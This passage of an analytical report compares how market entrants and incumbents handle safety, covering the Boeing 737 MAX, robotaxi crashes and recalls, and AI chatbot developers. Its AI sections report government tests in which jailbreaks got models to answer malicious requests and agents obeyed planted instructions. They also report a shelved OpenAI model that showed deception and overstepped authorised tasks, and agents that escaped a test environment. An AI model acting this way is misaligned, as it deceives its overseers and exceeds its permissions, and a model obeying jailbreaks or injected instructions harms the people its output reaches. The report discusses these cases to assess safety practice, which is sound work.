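Boeing weakened several safeguards against such a failure. In 2013, its employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. In 2016, it gave MCAS more power over the plane and, within hours, got the FAA's permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the extra power. The House Committee on Transportation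 and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015, an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not connect MCAS to the second sensor.

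Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its plans for retesting the plane's electronics. It isn't clear that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS. Boeing's effort to avoid pilot training is more directly connected to the crashes, because it left pilots unaware of the system pushing the nose down.

The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure." After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found the plane had complied with the agency's rules, which suggests the rules were too weak to catch the problem.

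A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The FAA then grounded the plane. By early 2020, Boeing put the cost at nearly $19 billion. Boeing had been making an estimated $12 million to $15 million in profit on each MAX, so the crashes cost it the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 planes. They also cost far more than the $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new plane.

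Airbus was in the same contest and also put new engines on an old design, without comparable crashes. But the A320 sits higher off the ground, with more room for large engines, so Airbus had an easier engineering problem. As with cerivastatin, competition did the most damage where the company's product was poorly suited to matching its rival's.

### Whether being the entrant was decisive

The five companies held very different market positions, and the evidence linking competition to their mistakes is stronger for some than for others.

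| Company | Position in the market | Evidence that competition weakened safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ValuJet | Start-up less than three years old | Indirect, from low fares and fast growth |
| Bayer | New to statins, established in other drugs | Good for the higher doses, indirect for the late warnings |
| Samsung | Largest smartphone maker | Circumstantial, from the dates |
| Ford | Established carmaker, new to American subcompacts | A court finding of haste, with some inference about the fuel tank |
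| Boeing | Established maker of the same plane | Internal documents on cost, schedule and training |

Boeing was the clearest incumbent, and its case has the best evidence of competitive pressure. It shows that established companies can also cut corners in a race. It doesn't show that they do so more often than new ones, partly because the available records are uneven. Congress had the power to obtain Boeing's documents, while no comparable record is public for Samsung.

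More of the companies were behind a particular rival than were new to the market. Bayer needed a stronger drug, Ford needed a small car, and Boeing needed a plane that burned less fuel. These cases fit the experiment in which players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Samsung fits less well, since it reached the market before Apple and was trying to stay ahead.

A fixed launch date is also less common in these cases than popular accounts suggest. Boeing worked to a strict timetable and Ford rushed its design, but Bayer made its most serious decisions after launch, and ValuJet's problem was the pace of its growth. The only features all five cases share are a strong rival and weak outside checks. Even the weak checks could mislead, because many products that never hurt anyone also passed through weak checks.

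In almost all of these cases the company had a lot to lose, and a more likely explanation for the failure is that managers underestimated the danger. Boeing, Bayer, Ford and Samsung could all pay large damages and had valuable reputations, and ValuJet was very profitable. A company that believes the risk of an accident is a hundredth of what it really is will buy the same safeguards as a company with a hundredth as much at stake. Boeing may have under-invested in safeguards because it assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds. A larger penalty would not have corrected that assumption unless it also made managers look harder at the evidence.

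ValuJet is the only case in which being new probably contributed much, because the airline had to build a system for supervising contractors while its fleet multiplied. This fits the rise in incidents among new airlines in their second and third years. But the 14 other low-cost airlines in the May 1996 comparison had about a seventh of ValuJet's accident rate, and AviationPros reported that low-fare and major airlines had nearly equal rates of fatal accidents over the following decade.

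## Driverless car crashes and recalls

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the AI product most like the older industries. Their mistakes can injure people on public roads. US companies have to report crashes to a regulator, and they issue formal recalls when they find a defect. The market also has a clear leader, Waymo. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

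That makes Waymo the incumbent, and Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Zoox the firms trying to catch up. None of the four was poor. Uber already ran a huge ride-hailing business, General Motors owned Cruise and Amazon owns Zoox, so being unable to pay damages probably explains little of what follows.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

By March 2018, Uber was testing 40 modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, each with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

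The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. The software also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. The car hit her at 39 mph.

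Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking might have saved the woman killed in the Uber crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber got the two systems working together within nine months of the crash, so the safeguard was feasible.

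The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It told investigators that switching to one operator let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Uber also knew that operators used their phones. It had caught 18 of them in under a year, even though it seldom checked the in-car videos.

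Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away and hired an experienced head of safety.

Uber's decision to remove the second operator is good evidence that it gave up a safeguard to move faster. But the NTSB did not establish that Uber did this because of Waymo, and a company with no rivals might also want to test more cars with the same staff.

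### What the federal crash reports leave out

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers driver-assistance systems, which need human supervision, as well as robotaxis. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash met certain criteria, such as causing a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment.

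At first, robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact. An amendment in June 2025 brought the threshold closer to the one for reporting a crash to the police. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for no longer requiring some reports and for doing little about companies that under-report.

The raw number of reports is a poor guide to safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described events such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Removing these left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation in use. After reading the description of each crash, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would not have reported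 577 of them to the police.

| Company | Crashes on public roads, 2021–24 | Possibly worth reporting to police | Of those, driverless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 64 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 41 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 0 |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 0 |

Waymo has the most crashes in every column, but it also drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. Human supervisors also make comparisons harder, because they can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. A good supervised record is therefore weak evidence of how a car would perform without a supervisor.

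Companies also fill in the forms differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the crashes marked "none" for 2021–24 would therefore yield 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. A tow doesn't necessarily indicate serious damage either. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, because companies collect cars that can't restart themselves even when the damage is slight.

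The companies write the crash descriptions, and nearly all of those that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out. Jang used a language model to work out from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

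### Cruise in San Francisco

In June 2022, Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, ahead of Waymo. In August 2023, California let both companies charge for rides across the whole city at any hour. Just over a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

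On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The DMV and Cruise disagreed about whether Cruise had shown officials the whole video at their first meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the company's staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

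In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so losing its permits and the public's trust cost far more than the fines. After an accident, the threat of losing a permit can give a company a reason to withhold the most damaging details.

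The dragging was a rare event, but Cruise's wider record also looks poor. Its driverless cars had 41 crashes that might have been reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Human drivers in San Francisco had 2.4 such crashes per million miles, so Cruise would have needed about 17 million driverless miles to match their rate. It had publicly claimed only a few million when it stopped. The comparison is rough, since Cruise drove mainly on busy city streets and human drivers fail to report many of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 9 of the 41 crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo, but the difference is too small to mean much.

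### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. On 3 September 2026, it started a commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) covers how Tesla decided that the car meets federal safety standards, and how much that decision depended on judging some of the standards inapplicable. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the Cybercab was already carrying passengers while the agency checked its certification.

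In October, the agency began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence but no crashes or injuries. Opening the evaluation is not a finding against Tesla.

Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months. That number means little without the mileage. If 50 Cybercabs each drove 100 miles a day, they covered about 300,000 miles in two months, and eight crashes would be 27 per million miles. With 500 Cybercabs, the rate would be under 3. Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis are growing faster than their mileage. However, the fleet is so small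 that a few more or fewer crashes could change the trend.

Some Tesla crashes are also weak evidence about its driverless software. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four reports that Tesla filed in the summer of 2026, one of them about a collision that happened while a person was operating the car remotely. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, cover deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, a different product used by millions of private owners who are supposed to watch the road.

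Zoox, which has a much smaller fleet, recalled all of its vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). The car was empty, nobody was hurt and the recall covered 105 vehicles, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), citing CNBC. Zoox had also issued several recalls in 2025 because its cars crossed lanes or failed to predict the movements of other road users.

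The smoke recall is hard to treat as evidence that Zoox under-invested in safeguards. The company knew of no earlier incident of this kind, and it recalled the fleet within weeks of the first incident.

Avride, a smaller entrant, has a more worrying record. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas. In some, Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 and said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

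### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo's crash rate is lower than human drivers' in every major study, but the studies differ in who conducted them and which human drivers they compared Waymo with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the first two studies in the table.

| Who calculated it | Driverless miles | Comparison | Waymo's result |
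| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's researchers | 7.1 million | Human crash data, adjusted for unreported crashes | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| The insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |

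The IIHS result is the most independent, although it relies on Waymo's own mileage data. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes.

Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a driverless car can be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a careful one. The injury figures also overstate Waymo's safety, because about half of its cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause injuries.

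None of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study was fatal, but this is weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet with the same rate would have about a one in three chance of having none.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit gates and chains. That December it issued another recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and said it had finished updating the software on 17 November. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating a crash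 in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The problem recurred, with 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of them a collision, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for closed lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

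A recall tends to cover a company's whole fleet, because the cars usually all run much the same software. The number of vehicles recalled therefore mostly reflects the size of the fleet, and Waymo's recall of 4,488 cars is no more damning than Zoox's recall of 105.

The recalls are consistent with the low crash rates, because passing a stopped school bus is dangerous but adds nothing to the crash rate unless it causes a crash. The IIHS data also contain no freeway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways before 2025. When Waymo expanded onto freeways, it was in some ways a new entrant again, and its excellent record on city streets was little help in judging the new risk.

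### Spending, experience or technology

Low spending on safeguards explains Uber's record best. The company removed the second operator, rarely checked on the remaining one and had nobody whose only job was safety. It fixed most of these problems within a year once it had a reason to. Inexperience probably contributed, since experienced safety managers would have been more likely to see the danger of leaving one bored operator to monitor the car.

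Cruise is harder to classify. Its software made a bad decision in a situation its engineers had apparently not prepared it for, which suggests inexperience. But Waymo was also fairly new to driverless service in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, Waymo had 17 crashes that might have been reported to the police in roughly 10 million driverless miles, while Cruise had 41 in probably far fewer miles. A lack of driverless miles can't be the whole explanation. Cruise may have expanded before its software was ready, as the models of racing to release would predict, or Waymo may have benefited from its longer period of supervised testing. Engineering inexperience also doesn't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its reports.

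Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Leaving out lidar makes each car cheaper. Whether Tesla is under-investing in safeguards depends mainly on how safely the cars can drive with cameras alone. Tesla could help settle this by publishing its driverless mileage and full descriptions of its crashes.

Zoox's recalls look more like the result of inexperience than of low spending, because most involve unusual situations or wrong predictions about what others will do. Experience evidently doesn't prevent all such mistakes, since Waymo still makes them after more than 200 million driverless miles.

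Five companies are too few to show that entrants in general take less care. If a company's safety had nothing to do with when it entered, the incumbent would still be the safest of the five about one time in five. A company's safety record also affects whether it becomes the leader. Uber and Cruise each gave up their robotaxi programmes after a serious crash. If Waymo had dragged a pedestrian in 2023, it might have lost its permits too, and Cruise could now be the incumbent with the good record.

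## Chatbots and general-purpose AI models

Chatbot companies are harder to classify as entrants or incumbents than robotaxi companies, whose market has one clear leader. Several chatbot companies were entrants in one market and incumbents in another when they launched their chatbots, and OpenAI, which was a start-up when the competition began, is now an established firm. Entrants can therefore look careless or careful on the same safety ratings, depending on which companies are counted as entrants.

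### The first chatbots

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. Google executives told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. This fits the theory that companies with more to lose take more care. But OpenAI was also worried about companies closer to its own size. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

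Microsoft and Google both responded in February 2023. Both were entrants in chatbots, but Google was the incumbent in search, where Microsoft's Bing was a distant second. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and journalists soon published hostile and threatening replies from it. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Google announced a chatbot called Bard and opened it to the public in March. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that one employee who tested Bard beforehand called it "a pathological liar" and another asked the company not to launch it. Google described Bard as an experiment.

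Google waited while it felt safe from competition and hurried once OpenAI launched, much like the incumbent in the earlier example that skips a test only after the entrant launches.

Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok that November. Meta added an assistant to its social networks. By 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were competing worldwide with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All of them entered a market led by OpenAI, and later also by Google and Anthropic.

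### Safety reports at release

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a report released with a new model. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released the model in July 2025 without one. xAI published a system card the following month. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless," and a researcher at OpenAI also objected. Both work for xAI's rivals, but nobody disputes that the report was missing.

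The established companies have also left gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro well after people could use the model.

Some followers publish much less. When Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, it published coding results but none for the model's safeguards or its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main body for testing AI models.

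A system card shows which tests a developer chose to describe, but not how much the developer spent on them or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

### Two independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Overall scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

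The table shows the overall score and the scores for three of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests of a company's main models, including tests by outsiders. "Safety framework" covers the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks and real incidents.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
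| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, a grade that depends heavily on what a company publishes. On current harms, they scored only one step below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta. So their low overall scores partly reflect how little they disclose.

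The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it can't verify what companies claim. A few indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, for example by returning its survey, which xAI didn't do this time. But those indicators are in only one of the six areas, so they can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

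Even the leaders did poorly by the panel's absolute standards. None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its main model would help people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. If the panel is right, the leaders are under-investing too.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were in the middle. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI, the university institute that summarized the results, concluded that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives.

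The type of customer may also matter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract, which people choosing a free chatbot rarely do.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that the researchers prepared reports for six companies that did not submit their own, including xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. A company that doesn't take part may score lower because outsiders miss some of what it has disclosed, but Anthropic still ranked in the middle.

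### How the definition of an entrant changes the result

The next table divides the nine companies in the AI Safety Index in three ways and averages their overall scores.

| Who counts as an incumbent | Incumbents' average | Everyone else's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, which had the first mass-market chatbot | 2.28 | 1.15 |
| Today's leaders: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 2.32 | 0.75 |
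| Companies that were already large in another industry: Google, Meta and Alibaba | 1.40 | 1.21 |

The second definition gives the largest gap. The three leaders take the top three places, which would happen once in 84 times if scores were unrelated to leadership. But Google and Anthropic were entrants in early 2023, and they may have become leaders partly because business customers trusted them. If so, their care helped them become leaders, and the gap doesn't show that being an entrant makes a company careless.

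The third definition comes closest to separating companies that had an established business to lose from those that did not, and the two groups' scores under it are nearly the same. In the original contest between Google and OpenAI, the start-up scores higher than the search incumbent, at 2.28 to 2.01. Anthropic entered the chatbot market after OpenAI and also scores higher.

By 2026, none of these companies was really new, except perhaps the Chinese ones in Western markets. xAI, for example, had been selling Grok for more than two years. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing leaders with followers than incumbents with newcomers.

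### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

Independent tests avoid relying on what companies publish. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four US ones. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

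DeepSeek's later models still have weak safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards could not reliably prevent it from helping with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. In the July 2026 tests, it refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public attacks designed to hijack an agent worked on it. However, it refused none of the 10 tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models, though fewer than the other Chinese models. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese followers that release open-weight models, so something else must explain the difference between them.

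The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of 10 attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechInformed. The test can't show whether Kimi's safeguards are weaker than those of US models, because the testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

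The GLM-5.2 comparison has a different weakness. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the US models with their developers' extra filters. It therefore compared a bare model with a complete product, and Z.ai's own service may have filters too. But the bare model is the relevant one for someone planning an attack, because anyone can download it.

CAISI also has a political role. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates." The independent test of DeepSeek V4 Pro makes it less likely that this role explains the findings. But these tests provide little evidence about followers outside China, such as xAI and Mistral.

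### Grok's failures

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI released Grok 4 the next day. It later apologised for the posts and blamed a change to its code.

A much larger failure followed when xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. People used them to undress women and children in photographs. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis reported by Bloomberg that found about 6,700 sexually explicit or "undressing" images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

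Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the image tools to paying users. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its network.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Virginia also argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent such images, and that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent."

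xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told Rankin that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. Musk has argued that other AI tools can edit images in the same way. Dave Sunday, the Pennsylvania Attorney General, called the misuse "all too predictable" and argued that xAI should have dealt with it before release.

Grok is the best evidence of under-investment among these companies, although no court has ruled on the states' claims. The harm was easy to foresee, and if Virginia is right about the other developers, the safeguard already existed and they could afford it. xAI had less reason to protect most of the victims because they were not its customers.

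It's less clear that xAI's position as a follower caused this. Virginia's account fits a company trying to catch up. But xAI had marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other AI systems reject, and a market leader with the same aim might have made the same choice.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

The leaders also appear to have cut corners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation could well save time without missing much, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months of testing.

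In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the rival.

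There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose a filter prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs $30 million in lost sales and delay. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without a filter, and 80% of the people who would cause harm can switch to it, the first filter prevents only $20 million of harm, and keeping it would cost society more than it saves.

The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. If the weaker model were good enough for only half the potential attackers, the filter would still prevent $50 million of harm and be worth keeping. A company that is losing sales because of its filter has a reason to overestimate how many attackers would switch. If every developer had such a clause, one careless entrant could give them all an excuse to cut back on safeguards.

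Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up, whatever other companies did. Under the new policy, it will consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a unilateral commitment no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

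A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the companies' voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

Gan's race model gives Kaplan's argument some support, since a common rule works much better in the model than one laboratory's restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support the option of a pause, but only if other major companies stopped at the same time on terms everyone could check. But restraint by one laboratory still helps a little in Gan's model, so the model doesn't justify abandoning it altogether.

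### Two releases that companies held back

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026, the same month it weakened its pledge. Because the models were unusually good at hacking, the company gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It waited until June to release a model of that class to the public, with stronger safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

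Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised how Anthropic responded to a backlash over its proposed AI law. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, and argued that the company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. But this argument could justify almost any release that keeps Anthropic near the front.

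OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

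The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments from outside scientists. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd to debate the halt at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

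These decisions are better evidence of care than a published policy, because delay costs money. They also show that competition doesn't always make a leading company rush. But Anthropic was months ahead, and the theory predicts that a firm with a comfortable lead can wait. OpenAI had less room to wait, but it had disclosed days earlier that its agents had escaped a test environment again, and another public failure could have been very expensive. Companies also have more reason to announce delayed releases than rushed ones, so two examples can't show which is more common.

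### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the gap in safeguards may exist because weaker models can do less harm, so a developer that is behind can reasonably spend less on safeguards. A fair comparison is therefore with the leaders when their models were equally capable. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 with capabilities about eight months behind the leaders, so it should be compared with the leading models of August 2025. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had added special safeguards to keep their models from helping people make biological weapons. Lower capability alone therefore doesn't seem to explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards.

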